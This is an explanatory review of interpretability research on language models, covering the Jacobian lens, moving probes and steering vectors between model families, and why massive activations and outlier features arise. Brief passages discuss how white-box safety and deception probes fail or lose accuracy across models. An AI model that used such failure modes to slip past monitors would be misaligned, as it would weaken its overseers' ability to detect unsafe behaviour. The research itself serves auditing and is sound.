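The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the model's own computation to estimate how coordinates change between layers. Suppose we increase one entry of a middle-layer vector by a tiny amount and record how much every entry of the final-layer vector changes, both at that token and at later ones. Repeating this for each entry gives a square table of rates of change, called a Jacobian. The table differs from one prompt to the next, so the researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts. With J as the average for a given layer, the lens is

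lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

For example, suppose the last layer represents "cat" on the first coordinate and "dog" on the second, but a middle layer stores "dog" on the first and later layers swap the two. A middle-layer vector of (3, 0) then means "dog", but the logit lens decodes it as "cat". The Jacobian for the swap turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), which gives "dog". If the Jacobian leaves every vector unchanged, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens are identical.

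Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens also corrects each layer, but it is trained to match the final output. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a forum post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, explains that such a correction can learn which conclusions usually follow from a concept and show them even if the model hasn't reached them yet. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a small change, which leaves little room for such associations. Still, the Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, it can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and Nanda expects some false positives.

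Nanda and two collaborators reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. They left out the first four tokens of each prompt because their vectors were unusually long, so even this method needs a precaution against extreme values.

*JLence*, a code repository, reports that five of six main findings held up on two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. When Gemma-2-9B was asked for the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the Jacobian lens ranked Paris first by layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens did. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens's top token matched the model's final prediction 11% of the time, compared with 3% for the logit lens. But in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well or better.

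Editing was less consistent than reading. The repository's author swapped the directions for France and China and checked whether answers about Germany stayed the same. They did in Qwen2.5-7B, but Gemma-2-9B began to give Beijing as Germany's capital, with a probability of 0.72. The finding that such interventions affect reasoning selectively did not replicate on any of the models. The author suspects that the selective effect appears only in much larger models.

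In an experiment on GPT-2 posted on a forum, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Outliers were part of the problem, since leaving out the first 32 tokens while building the lens improved the correct token's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. This fits with GPT-2's massive activations on the first token. But the logit lens still did better, typically ranking the correct token between 1 and 43. GPT-2 is also an unfavourable test for the Jacobian lens, because the logit lens works unusually well on it and the Qwen results suggest that small models gain little from the correction.

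*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes a variant that sorts a layer's activation vectors into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each. Separate averages might also keep tokens with extreme values from distorting the average for ordinary tokens.

### Controls for length and outliers

The studies differ in how far they exclude a geometric cause.

| Study | Models | Relevant control | Room left for geometry |
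|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | Llama 2 only | Compared lengths of difference vectors | Uneven variance |
| *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* | Gemma 3 only | Same models with narrow and varied training data | Very little for failures under changes of style |
| Fomin and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and Gemma, one method each | Near-perfect separation of the training contrast in Qwen and Llama | Shifted scores in the Qwen test |
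| Da Silva and colleagues | Up to 36 | Searched over strengths for function vectors | Outliers and uneven variance |
| Nadaf | Six | Searched over strengths, and rescaled and shifted each coordinate for the lens | Rotations and correlated coordinates |
| *JLence* | Four | Checked the Jacobian numerically on each model | Differences in outliers between families |

The training view is strongest in experiments that keep the model the same. These experiments show that poor examples are enough to break a tool, but not that differences in training explain why a recipe works on Llama and fails on Gemma. The studies that compare model families mostly did not alter outliers, and the families also differ in data, optimizer and design.

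Research on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a hidden quirk, comes closer to isolating the effect of training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that the training method strongly affects how interpretable such a model is. To separate the effects of geometry and training across model families, someone would have to repeat a study like Da Silva and colleagues' with spiked tokens left out and the activations centred and whitened. If the results then varied less between models, geometry would account for the reduction.

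## The case for shared structure: carrying a tool from one model to another

Rebuilding a tool for a new model with the same method requires new labelled examples, and the model's outliers or training may still spoil the result. The alternative is to translate the existing tool for the new model, which can work only if the two models organize information in similar ways.

This view grew out of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the hypothesis is that models converge on a common geometry as they become more capable, so examples related by the same concepts resemble and differ from one another in similar ways in each model.

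### Two rules for a linear map

Sadeghi and Becker connected Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with linear maps. They ran 12,800 texts from Wikipedia through each pair of models and fitted a matrix M and an offset b that predict model B's activation vector from model A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

They fitted a second map, N h_B + c, in the opposite direction. The texts had no truthfulness or sentiment labels for the maps to learn from.

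Adding a steering vector s to h_A changes the prediction for model B by M s, because b cancels in the subtraction. The corresponding steering vector for model B is therefore M s.

A probe's weights fit model A's vectors, but model B supplies only h_B. We therefore use the reverse map to estimate h_A, and apply the probe to the estimate:

w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀ w) · h_B + w · c

The last term is the same for every text, so it shifts the threshold without changing the AUROC. The probe's weights in model B are Nᵀ w, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns exchanged).

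Suppose model A stores two quantities as (x, y) and model B stores them as (100x, y). A probe with weights (1, 1) scores x + y in model A. The map from B back to A multiplies the first coordinate by 0.01, so the translated probe has weights (0.01, 1) and still scores x + y. If we sent the probe forward like a steering vector, its weights would be (100, 1) and its score would be 10,000x + y, in which y hardly counts. But (100, 1) is the right translation for a steering vector of (1, 1), because it raises both x and y by 1. The two rules agree when model B is a rotated copy of model A, but diverge when the models scale their directions differently.

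Using the steering rule to carry probes did the most damage in Gemma, whose directions have very uneven scales. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe (a negative share means a score below chance), while those carried with the correct rule kept 86% to 91%. In Llama and Qwen, probes carried with the steering rule still kept 62% to 87%. A team that used one formula for both probes and steering vectors might conclude that Gemma doesn't share the concept.

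### How much survives the move

The percentage for a transferred probe is its AUROC above chance divided by that of the target's own probe. For example, if the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the target's own probe has 0.96, the transferred probe keeps 0.40/0.46, or 87%. Sadeghi and Becker made 12 comparisons, covering two concepts and six ordered pairs of models. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91%. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector at the same level of side effect. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the probe.

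Nine of the 12 comparisons are inconclusive under the rules the researchers fixed in advance. Those rules counted a share of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak, and steering fell in between in all nine. Of the other three comparisons, one counted as shared for probing only and two as shared for both probing and steering.

The gap between probing and steering is also smaller than AUROC makes it look. AUROC can't exceed 1, so near that limit a substantial loss of separation lowers it only slightly. When separation is measured as the distance between the two classes' scores in standard deviations, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of it and beat steering in nine of the 12 comparisons instead of 11. All 12 comparisons reuse the same three models, so they aren't independent tests. The probes' advantage was clearer for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question.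 Probes kept 89% to 96%, while steering toward "I don't know" kept 30% to 79%.

Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which predicted 48% to 70% of the variance on new Wikipedia text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Maps into Gemma fit Wikipedia best, yet truthfulness steering transferred worst into Gemma (44% and 53%), probably because a few dominant directions account for much of Gemma's variance. A map can predict those directions well and still miss others that matter for a concept.

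When a model's geometry makes a tool built in it work poorly, the same kind of tool translated from another model can work better. A difference of class averages computed in Gemma detected sentiment poorly, but one computed in Llama or Qwen and translated into Gemma scored more than twice as far above chance. Differences computed in Gemma still performed poorly after translation into the other models, scoring 0.52 to 0.58. Across all pairs, a translated difference detected the concept about as well as it had in its source model (a correlation of 0.98), so it makes sense to build a probe in a model where the method works and then translate it.

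The results also gave fairly good support to the strong form of the shared-structure view, that models share the same structure apart from a rotation. When the researchers restricted the map to a rotation, or as close to one as the models' different widths allow, it kept 80% to 95% of probe performance in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, which carried sentiment into Gemma, it kept 57% and 76%. The researchers did not try steering with these rotations.

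### Describing a text by its angles to anchors

The second method uses a set of reference texts, called anchors, instead of a fitted map. We run the anchors through both models, then describe any new text by the angle between its activation vector and each anchor's.

Suppose two requests serve as anchors, one for a phishing email and one for a cake recipe. In model A, their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new request has the vector (0.87, 0.5), which is 30 degrees from the phishing anchor and 60 degrees from the cake anchor. Model B has three coordinates and longer vectors. Its anchors are at (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0), and the new request is at (0, 5, 8.7), which again gives 30 and 60 degrees. A probe that subtracts the phishing angle from the cake angle returns 30 in both models, despite their different widths, coordinates and vector lengths.

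Moschella and colleagues introduced these relative representations in 2023, and Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm used them to move probes between language models. Bakker and Louizos joined the vectors from all of a model's layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they didn't have to match layers between models. Moving a probe to a new model only requires running that model on the 300 or 600 anchors, without labels.

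They tested probes on three kinds of task. The trivia probe had to identify the correct option just before the model answered. The safety probe had to predict whether Llama-Guard-3-8B, a separate classifier, would classify the model's response as unsafe. The mathematics probe had to predict, after the model had generated 128 tokens, whether the solution would be correct. The trivia and safety tests used six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems, so the mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

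The researchers used each model in turn as the target. They picked the source probe that worked best on the other source models and applied it to the target unchanged. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Test | Target's own ordinary probe | Target's own anchored probe | Transferred anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
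| SciQ (science), two options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The paper's main result is that, averaged within each kind of task, transferred probes keep at least 85% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own anchored probe. Safety had the lowest average, at 85.0%, and the share on BeaverTails alone was 81%. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, it works out to only 59%.

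Two controls support the claim that the models share structure. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can run on the other. Ordinary probes copied between them averaged 0.48 on trivia, no better than guessing, while anchored probes averaged 0.94. In the second control, the researchers tried to match the unlabeled anchors of two models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Pairs from the same family matched much better than pairs from different families (46.8% against 5.3% on Toxic-chat), so the shared structure depends partly on the models being from the same family.

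The losses are larger at low false-alarm rates. With the threshold set so that 10% of safe responses raised an alarm, the targets' own anchored probes caught 82% of the unsafe responses on BeaverTails, and the transferred ones caught 64%. On Toxic-chat the figures were 66% and 53%.

Here, changing the training data, which the training view emphasizes, lowered scores more than changing the model did. Within a single model, anchored probes trained on BeaverTails scored 0.702 on Toxic-chat, compared with 0.875 for probes trained on Toxic-chat itself. Moving the BeaverTails probes to another model lowered their score further, to 0.651.

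### Failures despite readable information

The drop on TruthfulQA came mostly from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Its own probe identified the correct answers well, but probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, slightly worse than guessing. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model, choosing the right option 55.8% of the time. Across all the trivia tests, probes transferred better to more accurate targets (rank correlation 0.976).

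One possible reason is that the transferred probes detect which option the model is about to choose. Bakker and Louizos found that probes for the model's own choice transfer almost perfectly, at 0.98 or above. Such a probe would look like a truth probe in a model that is nearly always right, but would score near chance at detecting the truth in a model that is right half the time. If so, the transferred probes would be useless for catching a model that is about to give a false answer. Scoring them only on questions the target model gets wrong would test this.

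Transfer between models of different sizes was similarly asymmetric. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 scored by that model's own probe. Probes trained on the larger models scored about 0.51 on the smallest one, compared with 0.682 for the smallest model's own probe.

The researchers also tried three models from families outside the six-model pool. In the table below, the trivia columns show averages over six tests, and the last two columns show results for Toxic-chat.

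| Target | Trivia, transferred | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.902 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.936 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.944 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

Transferred probes scored lower on BeaverTails (0.575 to 0.792) than on Toxic-chat for all three models. The BeaverTails scores mean little because only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' responses were unsafe, or roughly two to ten in a test set of 200.

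The clearest failure was in mathematics, where transferred probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. Unlike the source models, GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers suggest that this may have contributed, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of other differences. GPT-OSS's massive activations are also very large, but they can't be a general barrier to transfer, because trivia probes transferred to it without difficulty.

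An auditor would like to know beforehand which transfers will fail, but measures of how well two models' anchors line up did little to predict them. Agreement between the distances had a correlation of only 0.146 with the AUROC of the transferred probes.

### Ten behaviours in five families

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) used anchors for steering as well as detection. They ran 300 benchmark prompts through a Llama, a Qwen, a Mistral, a Phi and a Gemma model and subtracted each model's average anchor vector. For each of ten behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and toxicity, they took the usual difference of averages and computed its cosine with every anchor. They could then compare the resulting 300 numbers between models and average them into one shared description, c.

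To steer a new model, they multiplied each of its centred and rescaled anchor vectors by the matching entry of c and added the results. Steering the new model requires no examples of the behaviour. In Mistral, raising the steering strength from −5 to +5 increased the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on the kind of prompts used to find the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks.

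Directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximize agreement between families, which somewhat inflates the figure. Some of the contrasting examples also differ in more than the behaviour. The toxic examples are online comments and the non-toxic ones are news items, for instance, so the directions could agree because they capture the type of text rather than toxicity.

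Gemma-2-9B had the same help with its layer, yet its average cosine with the other four models was 0.19. A classifier trained on the other models to tell the ten behaviours apart was right 16% of the time on Gemma, against about 83% on the rest. But much of the information seems to have transferred. The classifier recognized only 1% of Gemma's mathematics prompts, while a separate detector for mathematics had an AUROC of 0.97. Gemma's prompts were evidently still in the right order but had shifted relative to the boundaries learned from the other models.

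Sadeghi and Becker's results on Gemma-3-12B offer a likely explanation for the low cosine. Sentiment steering vectors translated into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference of averages, yet produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Correcting each model's direction for that model's covariance before the comparison raised the cosines to as much as 0.50 and 0.64. So Gemma seems to share the concept, but its plain difference of averages points mostly along directions that vary for other reasons. Kim and Han compared plain differences, and their Gemma model may have the same problem.

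### Do angles escape the outlier problem?

Angles don't depend on the length of a vector, but adding the same constant offset to every vector makes them all look alike, just as it inflates cosine similarity. Suppose model B in the phishing example has an extra first coordinate that is 1,000 on every text. The anchors become (1,000, 0, 10) and (1,000, 10, 0), and the new request becomes (1,000, 5, 8.7). The angles shrink from 30 and 60 degrees to about 0.30 and 0.57. The request is still closer to the phishing anchor, but the probe's score falls from 30 to less than 0.3, so it would never reach a threshold chosen in model A.

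A direction with a large variance does more harm than an offset. If the first coordinate instead varies between −1,000 and 1,000 for unrelated reasons, most angles will be close to 0 or 180 degrees, depending on that coordinate alone. Subtracting the average wouldn't fix this, but whitening would.

In their main method, Bakker and Louizos did not centre the vectors before computing angles. They also joined the layers without rescaling them, so a layer whose vectors are ten times longer has a hundred times the weight in the dot product. Their good results on most targets show that offsets and differences in scale between layers don't always prevent transfer. First-token spikes were unlikely to interfere, because the probes used activations from the end of the prompt or from the generated response.

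Their tests with small neural networks as probes suggest that the scale of the angles differs between models. Standardizing the angles with the source model's averages and standard deviations gave these probes scores of 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. Using statistics from the target's own anchors raised the scores to 0.765 and 0.780. The same change shifted the scores of linear probes by about one point at most. A constant offset could produce this pattern, since it shrinks all the angles together and leaves their order nearly intact, but so could other differences between the models.

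Centring might prevent probe failures like one found in another study. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) trained ordinary linear probes on uncentred activations. Average accuracy was above 99% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, but in Gemma-2-9B the probes were at chance on 25 of 27 concepts. The researchers suspect the cause was an interaction between the uncentred inputs and Gemma's normalization.

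Kim and Han centred their anchors, and Gemma still differed from the other models. Bakker and Louizos's trivia probes worked well on Gemma without centring. The two studies used different generations of Gemma and different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether centring helps. We also don't know how far angles avoid the outlier problem. Running the same anchored probes on the same models with raw, centred and whitened activations would test this directly.

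### Concepts in low-variance directions

Outliers would be less of an obstacle if concepts lay mostly outside the dominant directions. Acharya and colleagues tested whether they do in 17 models, using 27 contrasts between words, such as male and female or country and capital. They used the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. They ranked directions by how much these rows vary along them, from most to least, and calculated how each concept direction is spread across the ranked directions.

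On average, the directions needed to make up half of a concept's squared length held 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for random directions. Concepts therefore tended to lie in low-variance directions. However, the two Llama 3.2 models nearly matched the random baseline, and OLMoE-1B-7B fell below it. Features from sparse autoencoders also tended to lie in low-variance directions in the three models tested.

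This supports the shared-structure view less than it first appears to. The variance is that of the vocabulary matrix, W_U, and a coordinate can be very large in the residual stream without being unusual in W_U. Acharya and colleagues caution that the covariance of activations may show a different structure. They also studied single words, so the pattern may not extend to a concept like deception.

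An attempt to carry concepts between languages within each model failed. A rotation was expected to work better after whitening with the covariance of W_U, but it beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of 68 cases, compared with 51.0% when the same variances were assigned to random directions. If whitening helps to move tools between models, it will probably have to use the variance of the activations.

The side effects of steering also differed between model families. The researchers steered with either the part of each concept vector in the highest-variance tenth of directions or the part in the lowest-variance tenth. In Gemma-2-2B, at one steering strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. The high-variance part also raised perplexity more in two Llama models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. A rule for reducing side effects learned on Llama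 could therefore increase them on Qwen, even if both models represent the concept similarly.

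## Whether outliers are a by-product of design or something models need

If outliers come from design habits, new designs could remove them, and to the extent that the geometric view is right, tools would transfer more easily. If every good language model needs outliers, auditors will keep running into them. Researchers have studied the question by tracing how outliers form, by training models without them, and by deleting them from finished models.

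### How a spike forms and disappears

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 64 blocks, the massive activations appear at the fourth block and disappear at the 62nd.

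The feed-forward block multiplies one function of its input by another. For most tokens the result is unremarkable. On the coordinates that carry spikes, though, the output of that early block is close to

output ≈ λ · (s · x)²

Here x is the normalized activation vector, s is a trigger direction of length 1, and λ is a large constant. The spike coordinates have nearly the same s, so they spike together in fixed proportions.

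Squaring makes the block very selective. In LLaMA2-7B, x has 4,096 entries and a length of 64 (ignoring the learned constants). If x points in a direction unrelated to s, then s · x is typically about 1, and so is its square. If the cosine between x and s is 0.5, then s · x is 32 and its square is 1,024, so the block's output is about a thousand times larger.

The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text, and that matrix lines it up with s. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

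The spike then stays in the residual sum through the middle blocks, because the values they add are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Normalization makes the spike nearly the same for every token that has one. Suppose a first token has 2,600 and −1,500 on its two spike coordinates, a full stop has 1,300 and −750, and all other entries are about 0.2. After normalization, both tokens have about 55 and −32 on the spike coordinates and less than 0.01 everywhere else, so the next block receives almost the same vector from both.

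Attention heads use this constant. A head's weights on the available tokens come from a softmax, so they add up to 1 even when no token is useful. Many heads put most of their weight on a spike token, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink contributes little to the head's output, so the head has almost no effect. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

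This account doesn't explain why dozens of layers in between leave the spike unchanged. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, found a partial answer in three Llama models and one Qwen3 model. The matrices that read the residual stream give outlier coordinates little weight, while the matrices that write to it can still change them. The paper's term for this, "read-blindness", is too strong, because a typical outlier coordinate still gets 28% to 43% of the average squared weight in the attention block's value matrix, even in the layer that discounts it most. A probe on the raw residual stream doesn't apply this discount, so outliers can disturb it more than they disturb the model.

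### Training models without spikes

Retraining experiments provide the best evidence that spikes are a by-product. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio in the table roughly measures how many heads send much of their attention to a sink.

| Change to the standard recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
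|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Element-wise function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate computed from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss counted only after the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

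Queries and keys are the vectors that an attention head compares to set its attention weights. DynamicTanh, the element-wise function, squashes each entry separately, so a large entry can't shrink the others. The attention gate multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which lets the model switch a head off without an attention sink.

Four of the changes cut the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 41 without worsening perplexity. Spikes and sinks could also each be reduced without reducing the other. Extra normalization removed most of the spike but left the sinks, while ignoring short contexts removed most of the sinks but made the spike ten times larger.

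Extra normalization doesn't guarantee small outliers. It limits each entry of a block's output to the square root of the vector's width times a learned constant, but nothing limits the constant. Google's Gemma 3 models normalize each block's output as well as its queries and keys, yet Gemma-3-27B has the largest known peak of the models compared earlier. OLMo 2 also normalizes block outputs, and its first token's vector is barely longer than the others. An auditor therefore can't tell from a list of design features whether a model will have large outliers.

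### The optimizer's part

Outliers fall on single coordinates, which is odd because a model works equally well with its residual stream rotated. In theory, any large feature should be spread across many coordinates. When individual coordinates stand out anyway, researchers say the model has a privileged basis.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of the outliers in an Anthropic model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 if a vector's entries follow a bell curve and higher if a few entries are extreme. Replacing normalization with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. Models trained with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream performed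 as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

That left Adam, the usual rule for updating a model's weights, as the main suspected cause. Adam keeps running statistics for each weight and uses them to scale that weight's updates, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not test other optimizers.

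*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Average kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, scales each weight's updates separately. With stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't, kurtosis was 3 to 5, but training took eight times as long. The paper also introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the updates before computing Adam's statistics and then rotates them back. It reduced kurtosis to 3.0 with almost the same perplexity as Adam.

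Those models also used softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than 1. In a longer training run, Kaul and colleagues tried the two changes separately.

| GPT-2, 130 million parameters | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.9 | 515 | 142 |
| Softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 |
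| Both | 22.8 | 10 | 7 |

Softmax-1 reduced only the first-token outliers, and OrthoAdam mainly reduced those on other tokens, so the two kinds of outlier seem to have partly separate causes. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, both changes together cut first-token kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without raising perplexity.

A rotation can lower kurtosis without changing vector lengths, angles or outlier severity (γ), so low kurtosis doesn't mean that white-box tools will work well. A model with a kurtosis of 3 could still have an offset that leaves most of an SAE's features dead.

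We can estimate how much OrthoAdam would help such tools from the 350-million-parameter model, assuming it has GPT-2's usual width of 1,024 at this size. If the entries follow a bell curve after OrthoAdam training, the largest of 1,024 is a little over three times the typical size, and the vector's length is nine to ten times its largest value. The first token's largest value fell from 40,196 to 388, so its length fell from at least 40,196 to about 3,700. On other tokens, the largest value fell from 3,801 to 333, but the length fell only from at least 3,801 to about 3,100. Some of the improvement on these tokens may come from spreading the same length over more coordinates, which helps quantization but does little for a tool that depends on lengths or shared directions.

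*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) kept the standard optimizer and changed the design. Its Outlier Protected block removes the usual normalization, scales down what each block adds to the residual stream, and normalizes queries and keys to keep attention stable. A model with 1.2 billion parameters built this way matched the standard design's perplexity of 13.9. Its kurtosis stayed at or below about 20, in places 10,000 times lower than in the standard model. But the test used only about 4 billion training tokens, while commercial models train on trillions.

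Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, also limits outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that the spike's peak during training falls roughly with the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. The study also compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. So even if a model needs a spike somewhere, its position depends on the random seed.

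### Deleting outliers from finished models

Deletion experiments provide the strongest evidence that outliers are useful. In the 2024 study that defined massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

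Fixing the four values at their averages did no harm either, as perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model needs a large constant there, but the small variations around it don't matter. An auditor can therefore discard these values from a stored copy of the activations without losing much information about the text, but can't delete them from the running model.

Suppressing massive activations harmed some models but not others, according to work cited in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026). *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held the three largest coordinates at fixed values in each of a GPT-2, a Pythia and a Llama model, and concluded that the causal link between spikes and sinks depends on the architecture.

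The damage also depends on the task. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the first token's four largest coordinates before each full attention layer in six small models. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 52% to 29%. Accuracy fell only from 70% to 67% on a test of physical common sense, but from 37% to 4% on the hardest test of finding a fact in a long text. A team that checked only common-sense questions could wrongly conclude that the models don't need the outliers.

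Outlier features, which are large on most tokens, seem to have a different role in the last layer. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied coordinates whose median value was among the most extreme 1% in that layer. Eight models each had 4 to 38 of these coordinates. Setting them to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B.

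In most of the models, these coordinates make common words more likely. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier coordinates of Pythia-12B and zeroed the rest, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. Common words are a sensible default guess, and the other coordinates can outweigh that default when the context calls for a rarer word. But zeroing the outliers barely changed the accuracy of OPT-13B (42.7% to 42.5%) or Gemma-2-9B (48.4% to 48.0%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all models need them.

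### A trained model's needs and any good model's needs

The two sides often answer different questions. Deleting an outlier shows whether one trained model depends on it, while retraining shows whether a good model can do without it. Sun, Chen and colleagues did both and found that LLaMA2-7B collapses without its massive activations, but that a GPT-2 model trained with explicit bias vectors in its attention never develops them. Both models need a constant, which the GPT-2 model gets from the bias vectors and LLaMA2-7B has to produce through its massive activations.

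Qiu, Huang and colleagues, who mostly work on Alibaba's Qwen models, make the most detailed case that outliers serve a function in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026). They argue that models use outliers to control the scale of the other coordinates, since normalization shrinks the others when one grows. The learned constant that multiplies an outlier coordinate after this rescaling can be as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most others, so little of the outlier itself reaches the next layer.

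To test this, they trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Training failed when they capped activations at 100. With a cap of 1,000, it finished, but the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was slightly higher, at 1.970 instead of 1.964. They then added gates to the attention and after each normalization step, so that the model could rescale its vectors directly. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 430, and the loss improved to 1.951. Rescaling seems to be useful, but outliers are only one way to do it.

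Qiu and colleagues obtained a result that conflicts directly with the 7-billion-parameter experiments. When they replaced normalization with DynamicTanh, the loss rose by 0.259, or about 30% higher perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no increase from a similar change. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate of 0.0043, but their DynamicTanh model became unstable at 0.001, so they trained it at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for all of their designs. Outliers may therefore make training possible at high learning rates but be unnecessary at lower ones.

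*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a mechanism for this. During training, each token receives correction signals from the later tokens that attend to it, and these accumulate on a sink token. Normalization divides the signal by the vector's length, so a long vector protects the sink token from overly large updates. Removing large coordinates one at a time changed the signal in inverse proportion to the remaining length, as expected. No single coordinate was special, so any other way of limiting the signal might work too.

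In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tried to remove the need for outliers by splitting the residual stream in two. Layers could overwrite a scratch stream but could only add to a protected stream, which the model used to make its predictions. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, an outlier still appeared in the protected stream. It was smaller than in a standard model but more concentrated on the first token. A penalty on additions to the protected stream concentrated the outlier further.

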